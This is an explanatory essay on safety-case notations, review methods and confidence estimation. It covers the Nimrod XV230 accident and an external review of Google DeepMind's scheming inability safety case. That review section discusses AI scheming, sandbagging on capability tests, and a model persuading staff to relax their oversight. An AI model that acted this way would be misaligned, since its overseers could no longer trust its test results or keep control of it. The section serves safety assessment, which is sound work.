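Origin Consulting (York)'s *GSN Community Standard Version 1* (2011) contains a complete small example. It concerns an unnamed control system with three hazards and two protection systems. Written as an outline, with its wording slightly simplified, the main argument is:

- Goal 1: The control system is acceptably safe to operate.
  - Goal 2: The designers have eliminated or sufficiently mitigated all identified hazards.
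    - Strategy 1: Argue over each identified hazard.
      - Goal 4: The designers have eliminated hazard H1. *Solution: formal verification.*
      - Goal 5: The probability of hazard H2 is below 1 × 10⁻⁶ per year. *Solution: fault tree analysis.*
      - Goal 6: The probability of hazard H3 is below 1 × 10⁻³ per year. *Solution: fault tree analysis.*
  - Goal 3: The developers built the software to a safety integrity level appropriate to the hazards.
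    - Strategy 2: Argue over the level allocated to the primary and secondary elements.
      - Goal 7: The primary protection system meets level 4. *Solution: process evidence for level 4.*
      - Goal 8: The secondary protection system meets level 2. *Solution: process evidence for level 2.*

The context boxes refer to a definition of the control system, its operating role, the hazard analysis and a document listing tolerability targets. On average, hazard H2 may occur at most once in a million years, and H3 at most once in a thousand. Presumably H2 would do more harm, but the diagram only cites the targets, so a reader has to open that document to check that the two limits are right. If a thousand systems were in service, H2 at its limit would occur in one of them about once every thousand years.

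The argument about H1 uses formal verification as evidence, meaning a mathematical proof that a design or program satisfies its specification. Such a proof can rule out a hazard only if the specification rules it out and the real equipment behaves as the proof assumes. If a broken valve could also cause H1, a proof about the software would not eliminate the hazard.

A fault tree starts from an unwanted event and works back through the combinations of failures that could cause it. The example gives no calculation, but some invented figures show how one might go. Suppose that something goes wrong once every two years, and that H2 follows only if both protection systems then fail. Suppose also that the primary system fails on one such occasion in 10,000, and the secondary on one in 100. If the failures are independent, the yearly probability of H2 is approximately

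0.5 × 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻² = 5 × 10⁻⁷,

which is half the limit. Now suppose that the two systems share a power supply, and that on one occasion in 100,000 its failure disables both. This alone contributes 0.5 × 10⁻⁵, or 5 × 10⁻⁶ a year, which is five times the limit. The diagram would look the same in either case, because "fault tree analysis" in a circle does not reveal whether the analysts considered the power supply.

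The other half of the argument concerns how the developers worked. A safety integrity level (SIL) is a grade from 1 to 4, with higher grades requiring a more rigorous development process. Kelly notes that engineers usually regard arguments about process as weaker than direct arguments about the product, though the two can reinforce each other. A careful team is less likely to leave a dangerous fault in the software, but its care does not show that the software is free of them.

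Ovals beside the strategies contain two more statements, an assumption that the hazard list is complete and a justification that the allocation of integrity levels is "correct and complete". Neither has any evidence. If someone discovered a fourth hazard, the top goal could be false even if every goal about H1, H2 and H3 were still true. Goal 2 could also still be true, because it covers only the hazards the team had identified when it wrote the goal.

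The justification has a similar problem, because it asserts a fact about the system instead of giving a reason for the approach. Origin Consulting (York) acknowledges that a reader could reasonably question the choice of level 4 for one protection system and level 2 for the other, and ask for an argument to support it. It considers prompting such questions one of the main benefits of the notation.

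### Weaver's software arguments and reusable patterns

Weaver's research at York in the early 2000s concerned how to argue about software directly and how much assurance the evidence for those arguments provides. *Combining Software Evidence* (Weaver, Despotou and colleagues, 2005) uses the control software of a press as its example, which also appears in Kelly's work. The top goal of its argument is that the control system's logic is free of faults.

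One strategy is to show that the software meets all its safety requirements. The press must halt if the controls jam on, and the operation must abort if the operator releases them before the press passes its point of no return. Any single component failure must stop the press and sound a klaxon. The evidence includes black-box tests, which examine only inputs and outputs, and the controller's state machine, a model of its possible states and the events that move it between them. One low-level goal is that the transition to "Abort" includes the button signal going false.

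The second strategy deals with the software's identified hazards. It claims that the press can close unintentionally only if a component fails, and a fault tree and tests aimed at that hazard support this claim. This shows only that the software alone will not cause the accident. To show that the press is safe, someone still has to argue elsewhere that component failures are rare enough or that other safeguards will cope with them.

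The top goal is also stronger than its support justifies. Software could meet every listed requirement and contain none of the identified hazards, yet still have a fault that nobody thought to look for. The evidence would better support the goal "The logic has no fault that leads to an identified hazard."

Weaver and colleagues suggest developing the structure during design instead of drawing it at the end. If the team knows it will claim the press cannot close unintentionally, it can plan the fault tree and the tests before anyone builds the controller. Weaver and colleagues also think the method could work for properties other than safety, and sketch an argument that a software routine is of high quality.

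Many systems need similar arguments. Kelly and McDermid (1998), in *Safety Case Patterns*, observed that engineers reuse common approaches, especially within a well-defined field. They had begun publishing argument patterns in 1997. A pattern is a goal structure with some parts left blank. For example, the author fills in the goal "hazard {X} is sufficiently mitigated" once for each hazard. A solid ball on a link means the branch repeats, a hollow ball means it is optional, and a solid diamond marks a choice between branches.

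Kelly's original pattern catalogue offered solutions for separate parts of an argument and was not specific to software. Weaver created a catalogue for software, with patterns that fit together into a larger argument. He and his colleagues also recommend recording "antipatterns", examples of weak or flawed arguments that engineers should learn to recognise.

A pattern saves effort but makes it easy to fill in the blanks without thinking. SCSC therefore requires a description as well as a diagram. The description should cover when the pattern applies, the principles behind it, common pitfalls, and the work that remains after someone has used it, such as finding the hazards after using the hazard pattern.

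### The five building blocks of CAE notation

Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE) notation, which comes from the firm Adelard, has three main elements, while GSN has six. In a CAE diagram, an argument node sits between each claim and its support. *The future of goal-based assurance cases* (Bishop, Bloomfield and Guerra, 2004) describes Adelard's approach to building cases from the CAE elements.

In principle, an author could write almost anything in an argument node. *Building Blocks for Assurance Cases* (Bloomfield and Netkachova, 2014) derives a small set of standard steps, or "blocks", from the structure of real cases. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021) defines five of them. The table below redraws the H2 branch of the control-system example in CAE notation, using one block for each step and the invented figures for the fault tree. Each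 step starts from a claim that the previous step produced.

| Block | What the step does | Step in the H2 branch | Side-claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposition | Divides some aspect of a claim into parts | From "the risk from every hazard is tolerable" to separate claims about H1, H2 and H3 | These are the only hazards, and they do not combine to create another |
| Concretion | Gives part of a claim a more precise definition | From "the risk from H2 is tolerable" to "the probability of H2 is below 1 × 10⁻⁶ per year" | This limit is the right one for the system and its use |
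| Substitution | Replaces a claim about one object with a claim about an equivalent object | From the installed system to the design that the analysts studied | The two are the same in every respect that affects H2 |
| Calculation or proof | Computes or proves a value in the claim | From the probability of H2 to the frequency of dangerous occasions and the failure rates of the protection systems | The fault tree includes every route to H2 and treats shared causes correctly |
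| Evidence incorporation | Connects a claim directly to evidence | From "the primary system failed on no more than one test in 10,000" to the test records | The records are genuine and the tests represent real conditions |

The original GSN branch went from "all identified hazards" to H2's failure-rate target in one step, then directly to the fault tree. The redrawn version needs five steps, each with a place to state the condition that makes it valid. The shared power supply, which did not appear in the GSN diagram, would now contradict a written side-claim.

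Decomposition needs particular care because it requires both a complete list of parts and a claim that holds for the whole whenever it holds for every part. Bloomfield and Rushby call for evidence on both points. In SCSC's illustration of "divide and conquer", the claim that a system is safe rests on its sub-systems A, B and C being safe. That reasoning fails for two heaters that each draw a safe current but together overload the circuit they share.

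A side-claim can have its own argument. Adelard's team gives the example of replacing the claim that a component has a property with the claim that it meets a set of requirements. The side-claim is that the two claims are equivalent, and supporting it means showing that the requirements are well defined, complete and valid. If the requirements leave out part of the property, a component could meet all of them and still lack the property.

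Substitution is also important in proposed safety cases for advanced AI systems, because developers can test a system only on a limited set of tasks. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes the block as a way to turn "something measured" into "something useful". *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) outlines an argument that a model is incapable of certain cyberattacks. It allows the second object to be "similar" to the first, whereas Adelard's definition calls for an equivalent one. The side-claim has to establish more when the two objects are less alike.

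Some side-claims are too large to argue from scratch in every safety case. Fault tree analysis, for example, has its own methods, notation and textbooks, so an author can refer to it as an external theory. Experts can review such a theory once, and many safety cases can then use it. The author still has to show that the theory applies to the system. For a fault tree, this includes checking that the analysts treated shared causes properly.

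Writing out side-claims makes diagrams much bigger, so Bloomfield and colleagues often omit them from their own templates, though they say a real case would have to state and justify them. When an author knows that a step is incomplete but not what is missing, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that a software tool could insert a side-claim reading "something missing here". This side-claim would have no supporting evidence, so readers would see the gap.

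### What each notation makes visible

GSN emphasizes what surrounds a claim by giving context, assumptions and justifications their own shapes. A reader can see at a glance which documents define the terms and which statements the author has left unsupported. CAE emphasizes the steps between claims when authors use the building blocks with their side-claims.

An example from SCSC shows the difference. To explain what a strategy does, SCSC compares it to a note between two lines of algebra:

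3xy³ + 2x²y² + 5xy = 17y  
(divide both sides by y)  
3xy² + 2x²y + 5x = 17

The note describes what was done, but the step is valid only if y is not zero. When y is zero, the first line is true for every x, but the second is true only when x is 3.4. Bloomfield and Rushby give the same condition as an example of a side-claim, since a fraction with denominator y is undefined when y is zero. A GSN author could record the condition as an assumption, but a strategy does not prompt the author to look for it.

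The same applies to the completeness of a hazard list. In the control-system example it is an assumption, which by definition has no support. But GSN authors can also make it a goal, which needs evidence, as SCSC does in another example with "all relevant hazards are identified". Both notations can therefore express the point, and a careful author will do so in either. The building blocks help mainly by prompting authors to consider the question at every step.

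Wei, Kelly and colleagues (2019), in *Model Based System Assurance Using the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel*, consider GSN more fine-grained than CAE, and add that it supports patterns and modular arguments. They include GSN's originators. Their judgement fits CAE's three basic elements better than CAE with building blocks and side-claims.

Neither notation removes the need to interpret a diagram. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) lists several matters that GSN leaves to expert judgement, including how far context extends, what to do with conflicting evidence, and whether a goal needs all its supporting branches or only one. The 2021 standard settles part of this by specifying that context applies to everything below it and that a goal with two strategies needs both. Authors may not always intend both to be required.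 The argument for the press at the Whatford plant has one branch about hazards and another about compliance with standards, and an engineer might well regard the second as a useful extra. On a strict reading, however, the top goal would lack enough support if the press failed to comply with one minor regulation.

Experts also describe the strength of a GSN step differently. Weaver and colleagues describe GSN arguments as inductive, so true sub-goals make the goal above probable but not certain. The 2021 standard treats the diagram as an assertion that the sub-goals are "sufficient to establish" the goal. SCSC adds that drawing the diagram does not make the assertion true, and leaves readers to decide how far they believe it.

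### Tables, outlines and plain text

Engineers can present a safety case without a diagram. ASEMS Online's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees*, guidance from the UK Ministry of Defence, recommends diagrams for making reasoning explicit but states that safety cases in other forms are not necessarily "improper or inferior". People also differ in whether they follow a complicated argument more easily in pictures or in words.

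Kelly's main complaint is about badly written text. He quotes a passage from a real safety case that carries forward assumptions from one document, refers to a numbered hazard in another, and mentions operating limits yet to be introduced. It is hard to tell what the passage claims. He also gives an example of clear text, which names a safety requirement, lists the two provisions that meet it (physical barriers around the source of the hazard, and a system to protect them), and refers the reader to the details of each. A diagram of those few lines would add little.

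Text is also easy to work with, because anyone can search it, edit it without special software, and compare versions line by line. A large diagram has to continue over many pages, with markers to show where each branch resumes. The outline of the control-system example above gives the original diagram's main argument in about a dozen lines.

It also shows that an outline is weaker than a diagram when the same evidence supports more than one goal. The fault tree analysis supports two goals, so it appears twice in the outline, whereas a diagram can show it as a single circle with two arrows leading to it. If the analysts found an error in the fault tree, a reader of the diagram could follow the arrows up to every affected claim. A reader of a long outline would have to search for each mention, and could miss some if the name varied. *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* (Kelly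 and McDermid, 1999) treats this as a serious problem for conventional safety cases, in which engineers often have to do "detective work" to find out what a change affects. A table with a unique number for every claim and item of evidence would solve much of the problem without a diagram.

Kelly reports that companies using GSN found arguments easier to understand and reached agreement faster. He presents this as the companies' experience, not a controlled comparison, so it is hard to tell how much of the benefit came from the diagrams. Dividing an argument into single claims and stating what supports each one probably helps even without a diagram.

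A tidy diagram can also make a poor argument look better than it is. ASEMS Online warns that a badly applied notation "might give an unrealistic impression of rigour", and that people find it harder to notice what is missing from an argument than to review what is there.

### A machine-readable format

Many software tools can draw GSN diagrams, but their makers have defined the notation's internal structure differently, so a company may be unable to open a supplier's diagram in its own tool. The Object Management Group, a computing standards body, created the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel (SACM) partly to solve this problem. A metamodel specifies what kinds of element a file may contain and how they may connect. Wei and colleagues, who helped to write SACM, show how to convert GSN and CAE structures into it.

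When the argument is stored in this form, software can check that it is well formed, for example that no strategy leads straight to a solution. It can also generate a written report or combine separate arguments about the parts of a system. SACM 2.0, which the Object Management Group released in March 2018, has features that the diagrams lacked at the time. Authors can define a controlled vocabulary, so that "press" means the same machine in every claim, and can record counter-arguments. They can also link an item of evidence to the file or design model behind it. If someone changes the design, a program can find the claims that depend on the old version.

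Wei and colleagues also want systems to re-evaluate their own assurance cases during operation. In one European project, sensor data updates models of the system's reliability, and a program periodically checks whether the argument still holds. This works only for claims that a computer can evaluate, such as whether a failure rate is below a limit. SACM allows authors to write claims in formal languages for this purpose, but it also accepts ordinary sentences. For a sentence such as "the design provides adequate protection features", a program can confirm that an inspection report is attached, but someone has to read the report to judge whether the protection is adequate.

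## Reviewing a safety case and estimating confidence in it

The reviewer of a safety case is usually a regulator, customer or independent assessor, who normally knows the system less well than the people who wrote the argument. Kelly presented a staged review method at a workshop in 2007, and SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) reproduces it. The method has four steps, each harder than the last, followed by an audit of the evidence.

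### Kelly's staged review

The reviewer first identifies the claims, strategies, assumptions, context and evidence. This step takes little effort if the author used GSN correctly, and it exposes diagrams that only look like arguments, such as those with no real claims. The reviewer then checks the argument's form, looking for circular reasoning, claims with no support and evidence whose role in the argument is unclear. Software can do some of this checking.

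In the third step, the reviewer asks whether the author has explained enough for an outsider to follow. Authors often skip reasoning that seems obvious to them, or use a term that only their colleagues understand. The reviewer can ask for the missing explanation before continuing.

The reviewer criticises the argument and tries to defeat it only after completing the earlier steps. This order saves work, since an argument may look weak just because its author explained it badly. The control-system argument in the previous section would pass the second step, since all its goals lead to evidence. But it would be vulnerable at the fourth step, when the reviewer would ask why anyone should assume that the hazard list is complete.

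SCSC lists six qualities to consider in this last step.

| Quality | What the reviewer asks | Example of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Does the support reach the whole conclusion? | The claim concerns all hazards, but the evidence concerns only some |
| Dependency | Are separate lines of support really separate? | Two analyses start from the same flawed model |
| Definition | Is the claim too narrow or too loose to be useful? | "The system is safe on Tuesdays" |
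| Directness | Does the evidence address the claim itself? | Evidence about the development process supports a claim about the product |
| Relevance | Does the evidence concern this system? | The tests used an earlier version of the software |
| Robustness | Could a small change overturn the result? | The system only just meets its target |

A deliberately pessimistic analysis that only just meets the target may be more convincing than an optimistic one that meets it easily. SCSC also advises reviewers to name the fault, because an author can act more easily on "lack of coverage" than on "insufficient argument".

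In the audit, the reviewer checks that each item of evidence exists and shows what the author claims. If the author writes that the team has closed every hazard in the hazard log, the reviewer checks the log. Evidence is less trustworthy if it contains mistakes, or if inexperienced analysts or unproven software tools produced it. Omissions are harder to catch, because the reviewer has to know the field well enough to notice what is missing.

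### Rebutting, undermining and undercutting

In the fourth step, reviewers look for the rebutting, undermining and undercutting defeaters described earlier. The table extends an example from SCSC to cover all three. In the example, a police officer claims that a driver broke the speed limit, and the evidence is a radar reading of 80 miles per hour.

| Kind of defeater | Target | Example | A possible reply |
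|---|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The claim | The car's data recorder shows that it stayed within the limit | The recorder came from another car |
| Undermining | The evidence | The radar gun reads 30 miles per hour too high | A test that morning found no error |
| Undercutting | The step from evidence to claim | The car was on a private road, where the limit does not apply | The road is public |

A rebutting defeater gives a reason to think the claim is false but may not show where the argument went wrong. The other two identify a fault but leave open whether the claim is true. If the radar gun was faulty, the driver may still have been speeding. Similarly, an engineer who learns that a test was invalid does not yet know whether the system is dangerous.

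SCSC acknowledges that its standard uses "rebuttal" and "undercutting" inconsistently. The part on review defines them as the table does. In the part on drawing challenges, "rebuttal" means a challenge with its own supporting argument, and "undercutting" means one that appeals directly to evidence, whatever the target. Reviewers can avoid confusion by stating exactly what they are challenging.

GSN shows a challenge as a dashed arrow and marks any element it defeats with a cross. If someone answers the challenge, the cross is removed. Deciding how a defeat affects the rest of the argument takes judgement. For example, a goal might have three lines of support, from the design, the development process and experience in service. If a reviewer defeats the support from service experience, the goal may still stand, but with weaker support.

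Reviewers also have to decide when to stop. Someone can always imagine another circumstance in which the premises of an inductive step are true and its conclusion is false. SCSC therefore recommends using undercutting with restraint, so that nobody spends years pursuing certainty that the argument can't provide.

### Eliminative argumentation

In *Eliminative Induction*, Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein propose that an engineer build confidence in a claim by listing the reasons why the claim might be false, the evidence wrong or the inference invalid, and then trying to eliminate them. This approach, now known as eliminative argumentation, differs from the usual practice of collecting reasons to believe the claim. *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument* (Goodenough, 2015) defines confidence as "absence of doubt", so it increases with each doubt the engineer removes.

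For the joiner's shelf, this would mean checking the scales, looking up how fast the board sags and examining the wall for crumbling plaster, instead of repeating the sandbag test.

The Software Engineering Institute's *Perfect Argument — Imperfect World* (2015) applies the method to mathematical proofs too, where one remaining doubt is whether the real system matches the model.

BlackBerry QNX's *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* describes how the company, which makes operating systems for cars and other equipment, combined this approach with GSN. Its engineers record all their doubts and try to argue that the system is unsafe. This gives them a reason to look for danger, which can help counter confirmation bias, the tendency to notice evidence for what one already believes. The paper reports the company's own experience, not a controlled trial.

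The weakness of the method is that a team can eliminate only the doubts it has thought of. It may remove all three doubts on its list when a more thorough team might have listed thirty. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) therefore aim for "indefeasible" confidence, which means that no credible doubt remains that could change the conclusion. They assess this by examining the soundness of the logic, the probability that the claims are true, the objections of critics, and the risks that remain.

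### Recording doubts on Defeater Cards

Engineers can lose track of a doubt, or of why someone dismissed it, especially when staff leave or the system changes. *Defeater Cards* proposes a standard record for each doubt, or "defeater". Researchers at Iowa State University reviewed 46 papers, drew up 16 criteria for documenting a defeater and arranged them under six questions. In one of their examples, the claim is that a small drone can fly safely in the current wind, and the defeater is that it might meet unexpected wind shear or turbulence higher up. The entries in the last column below are invented.

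| Question | What the card records | Possible entry |
|---|---|---|
| What? | The doubt and how someone found it | Wind shear could overpower the drone; a pilot noticed this on a test flight |
| Who? | The contributors and their expertise | A test pilot and a flight-control engineer |
| When? | The version and stage of development | Second version of the controller, before commercial use |
| Where? | The conditions and the part of the system | Flights above 60 metres; the flight controller |
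| Why? | The reasoning, severity and likelihood | The only wind sensor is near the ground |
| How? | The response, its limits and the remaining risk | Fly below 60 metres; reopen the card if that limit changes |

The card also preserves objections that the team rejected, so a later engineer who wants to fly the drone higher can see that the old answer depended on the height limit. The researchers have tried the cards on two systems but not yet tested them with users, so it is unclear whether busy engineers would keep them up to date.

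### Why a probability for the whole case is hard to justify

At the end of a review, a manager may ask how likely it is that the main claim is true. In *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence*, Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2012) raise the prior question of whether confidence measures how likely a claim is to be true or how justified someone is in believing it.

A reviewer's confidence in a safety claim is easy to confuse with the probability stated in the claim. If an engineer claims that a hazard will occur less than once in a million years, that figure describes the machine. A reviewer who is 95 per cent confident in the claim is judging the argument for it. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* compares this confidence to the record of a forecaster who predicts sunshine and is right 19 times in 20. A forecaster soon builds up such a record, but the reviewer of a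 new kind of system usually has nothing comparable.

Combining the figures causes further trouble. Suppose that a claim depends on ten sub-claims, all of which must be true, and that a reviewer gives each a probability of 0.95. If they are independent, learning that some of them are false would not change the probability of the others. The probability that all ten are true is then

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60.

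A reviewer rarely knows that the sub-claims are independent. In the worst case their failures never overlap, so the ten doubts of 0.05 simply add up:

1 − (10 × 0.05) = 0.50.

In the best case, all ten sub-claims would be false in exactly the same circumstances, and the probability that all ten are true would be 0.95. A reviewer who does not know how the sub-claims depend on each other can guarantee only a probability of at least 0.50. With twenty sub-claims, that guaranteed minimum would be zero.

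The side-claim that these ten sub-claims are enough must also be true. If it too has a probability of 0.95, the two lower figures fall to 0.57 and 0.45. These figures measure how much support this argument provides, not how likely the system is to be safe, because a system can be safe even when one of the sub-claims is false.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* applies both calculations to part of an argument about AI and cyberattacks. That part has only seven components, but 95 per cent confidence overall requires about 99.3 per cent in each. The two methods agree closely because the doubts are small. Seven doubts of 0.7 per cent add up to 4.9 per cent, close to the overall doubt of 5 per cent. It would be very hard to justify 99.3 per cent confidence in a judgement about what attackers will do, and a complete safety case would have many more components.

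### When two lines of evidence are not independent support

Confidence can rise again if a claim has two separate lines of support, either of which would be enough. Suppose two analyses each have a one-in-ten chance of missing a serious fault. If their misses are independent, the chance that both miss it is 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a hundred.

Now suppose that both analysts worked from the same description of the system, and that half of the faults each would miss are left out of that description. Both analysts miss those faults, so the chance that both miss the fault is at least one in twenty. That is five times the earlier figure, or more if their remaining misses sometimes coincide. SCSC calls this a "dependency" fault, and it can occur even when two different firms produced the reports.

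A second analysis adds less than it appears to if learning that the first had missed a fault would make a reviewer expect the second to miss it too. Common reasons include using the same model or test data, or two teams misreading a requirement in the same way. Agreement between the results does not rule this out, since two analyses that miss the same fault will also agree.

### The dispute over numerical methods

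Researchers have also proposed more elaborate ways to calculate confidence. Graydon and Holloway of NASA examined twelve of them in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016). Some use Bayesian networks, in which an analyst enters probabilities for the evidence and a program calculates the probability of the claims above it. Others record belief and uncertainty separately, so that weak evidence for a claim does not count as evidence against it.

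Graydon and Holloway tried to reproduce the published example for each of the twelve techniques, then looked for a case in which the technique gave an implausible answer, altering that example where possible. They found such cases for nine techniques. They also found little evidence that any of the twelve would give trustworthy results in practice, since most proponents had offered only an example with a plausible answer. They worry that a nonsensical calculation can look rigorous enough to persuade a decision-maker.

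One technique for estimating confidence in a safety case uses weighted averages. In its published example, confidence that a computation is correct is the weighted average of confidence in the specification and confidence in a proof. If the weights are equal, the proof is flawless and the specification is plainly wrong, the average is in the middle of the scale, even though a proof that software meets the wrong specification gives little reason to trust what it computes.

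A counterexample does not show that a technique is worse than unaided judgement on average. Graydon and Holloway accept this, but argue that the technique's proponents would need controlled experiments or historical studies to show that it is better. They recommend against using these techniques as part of the basis for approving a critical system until such evidence exists.

Defenders of numerical methods mostly make more modest claims. Rushby, who describes himself as optimistic about probabilistic methods, concedes that there is no generally agreed way to assess inductive arguments. NCC Group (2024), Adelard's parent company, says in a presentation that the purpose of the calculations is to explore trade-offs, "not deliver verdict". An evaluator gives the verdict in words, after examining the case and other relevant documents. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* finds credible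 numbers very difficult to obtain, but reports that trying to estimate them can improve the safety case, partly by showing which doubts matter most.

A newer method answers the objection to the formulas more directly. It uses only elementary probability, including bounds like the one calculated above, and varies the calculation according to how much the sub-claims depend on each other. Its developers show that it avoids the counterexamples that Graydon and Holloway found. The objection about evidence remains, because even a correct formula will give a poor result if the analyst guesses the inputs.

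### An external review of Google DeepMind's scheming case

In May 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind published a safety case for internal use of Gemini 2.5 Pro. They argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, or covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. This is an inability argument, so they did not have to show that the model's aims were harmless.

The researchers' argument has two branches. They first claim that to cause severe harm, a model needs both stealth equal to that of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness, meaning knowledge of its own circumstances that it can use to reach a goal. They then use test results to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities.

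*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team of six reviewed this argument. The authors came from Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce, SaferAI, and City St George's, University of London. Each team member spent about one day a week on the review for three months, roughly four person-months in total. The team had experience of safety engineering, AI governance and model testing, but some members had never worked on a safety case. They used Assurance 2.0, which Bloomfield had helped to create, so the review was not an independent test of that method.

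The reviewers contacted DeepMind only to clarify the main claim at the start and to invite comments on a draft near the end. They first read the case separately and wrote down their doubts, to avoid influencing each other. These notes already contained many of the eventual findings, and the more experienced reviewers had spotted more of them.

The team then divided the work. Two people each took one branch of the argument, searched it for defeaters and criticised the other's findings. Two weighed the test results. The team also worked out ways the model could cause severe harm, and wrote its own description of the system and three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that DeepMind had not justified its conclusion.

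#### Faults of form

The main claim was that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", but the supporting argument dealt only with scheming. The abstract described the model more cautiously, as "almost certainly incapable". The diagram left "model X" and "deployment Y" unspecified, so the reviewers could not tell whether internal use meant use within DeepMind or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

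DeepMind had not defined "severe harm" in the safety case, so the reviewers had to choose their own threshold of a single incident causing more than $1 billion in losses, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. They also found missing side-claims, and evidence attached directly to claims with no argument explaining why it supported them.

#### Faults of logic

The main inference is valid, because if severe harm requires both stealth and situational awareness, a model that lacks either cannot cause it. But the reviewers doubted that severe harm requires both. A user's prompt might supply information the model could not have worked out itself, and a model with no stealth might openly persuade staff to relax their oversight. The reviewers therefore recommended arguing that the model has neither ability.

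That change would not answer their broader objection that severe harm may require neither. DeepMind had claimed that humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. The reviewers cited the faulty CrowdStrike update of July 2024, which disrupted 8.5 million Windows computers, and a software error in 2012 that cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes. CrowdStrike is a good counterexample to the claim as DeepMind worded it. Knight Capital is a weaker one, because its losses fall short of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold. Both were accidents, so neither shows that a person or a model could deliberately cause such harm without stealth. If DeepMind narrowed the claim to deliberate harm, these two examples would no longer contradict it, but the claim would still need evidence.

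The reviewers listed 20 defeaters, and DeepMind had already identified half of them. One was that the model might have deliberately underperformed in the tests, which researchers call sandbagging. DeepMind expected its conclusion to hold for the near future anyway, but did not estimate the remaining risks or explain why they were acceptable.

#### Weighing the tests

DeepMind used eleven tests of situational awareness. In nine of them, the model had to notice that it could finish a task only by changing a configuration file, so the reviewers counted about three distinct tests. A model might also fail these tests because it is poor at using software tools, not because it lacks awareness.

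For each claim, the reviewers asked whether the results would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. They found moderate support for the narrow claim that the model did not reliably show the abilities the tests measured. They found weak support for the claim DeepMind needed, that the model lacked those abilities in real use, where it might have tools, memory and information from earlier sessions.

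They reported these judgements in words because the probabilities would have been highly subjective and the tests overlapped. The two people who did this work found it a useful discipline, but not one whose results were directly useful. The team did not estimate overall confidence because it saw little value in doing so while the argument still had unresolved logical faults.

#### Recommendations

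The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had published it as research. They judged it as the basis for a deployment decision, so much of their criticism would matter less if it was only research. They also praised DeepMind for setting out its argument unusually clearly and publishing its tests.

They recommend that a developer who does rely on a safety case should give reviewers:

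- the argument in a structured form, with the decision it supports, the exact system and setting, and the date or changes that would end its validity;
- a log of hazards, targets for reducing the risks, and the developer's own view of where the argument is weakest;
- full details of the tests, including how the developer chose the pass marks and what it did to detect sandbagging;
- representative records of the model's behaviour and, where possible, the chance to run tests themselves.

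The reviewers advise others to work out the routes to harm before reading the developer's list, and to form their own views before discussing them. They also recommend several rounds of challenge and reply. Their four person-months were enough for only one round, and AI companies are under commercial pressure to release models quickly. With closer contact with the developer, the reviewers could have sent the case back as soon as they found that basic information was missing, instead of spending weeks reconstructing it.

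## The Nimrod failure and the dispute over whether safety cases work

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft, XV230, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. QinetiQ, the independent adviser on the Nimrod's safety case, had signed off the manufacturer's work without reading any of its reports. By contrast, the six people who reviewed DeepMind's argument spent three months on it.

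Three years after the accident, the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave published *The Nimrod Review* (2009), his investigation into the wider causes. He called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and concluded that a competent one would have prevented the accident. The defence secretary apologised the day the review was published, in the Ministry of Defence's *MOD responds to publication of Nimrod review* (2009).

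### Compiling the Nimrod safety case

Haddon-Cave traced the fire to three design decisions, according to the review's executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. In about 1969 Hawker Siddeley fitted a hot-air duct for starting the engines. In about 1979 British Aerospace added an air-conditioning pack that used the same hot air, and in about 1989 it fitted permanent equipment for refuelling in flight. On XV230, fuel most likely overflowed during refuelling, ran back along the fuselage, entered a bay low in the aircraft and ignited on the hot pipework.

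The Military Aviation Authority adds that quite possibly nothing on the aircraft had broken. The valve that released the fuel and the duct that ignited it were both working as designed, so an analyst who looked only for component failures could have missed the danger.

Work on the safety case lasted from 2001 to 2005. BAE Systems, the successor to both manufacturers, carried out the first two phases, and a Ministry of Defence project team carried out the third. BAE Systems left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified". Hazard H73, the risk of a catastrophic fire from the hot duct, was in both groups.

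At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the project team and QinetiQ the impression that it had finished the task. Haddon-Cave found that the company deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left unresolved, many with only a vague recommendation for further work. The project team then assessed the outstanding hazards itself and rated H73 "Tolerable".

The documents also described an aircraft that differed from the one in service. The table gives four of the errors the Military Aviation Authority lists.

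| Statement in the safety case | The aircraft in service |
|---|---|
| A fire detection and suppression system protected the bay | The bay had neither |
| The cross-feed duct was in use only while the engines started | Crews used it routinely throughout the flight for air conditioning |
| Insulation kept the surface of the ducts cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, was in poor condition in places, and did not cover some parts at all |
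| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | Couplings leaked about 30 times a year in 1988 and once a fortnight by 2006 |

A crew member could have corrected the second statement, and a mechanic the third and fourth. But Haddon-Cave (2017) told nuclear engineers in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that very few people at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrod's base, knew the safety case existed. The full version could be accessed from only one terminal, at a BAE Systems site in Chadderton. The first error may have done the most harm, because a reader who believes a bay can put out its own fires has less reason to ask how a fire might start.

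### "Safe anyway"

The project team missed several chances to find these errors. It put a relatively junior person in charge of the work, did not read BAE Systems' reports carefully, and never properly appointed an independent auditor. According to Army Technology, the team's leader admitted at the inquest that the hazard assessment contained mistakes, and called placing fuel couplings beside a hot pipe a "fundamental design flaw".

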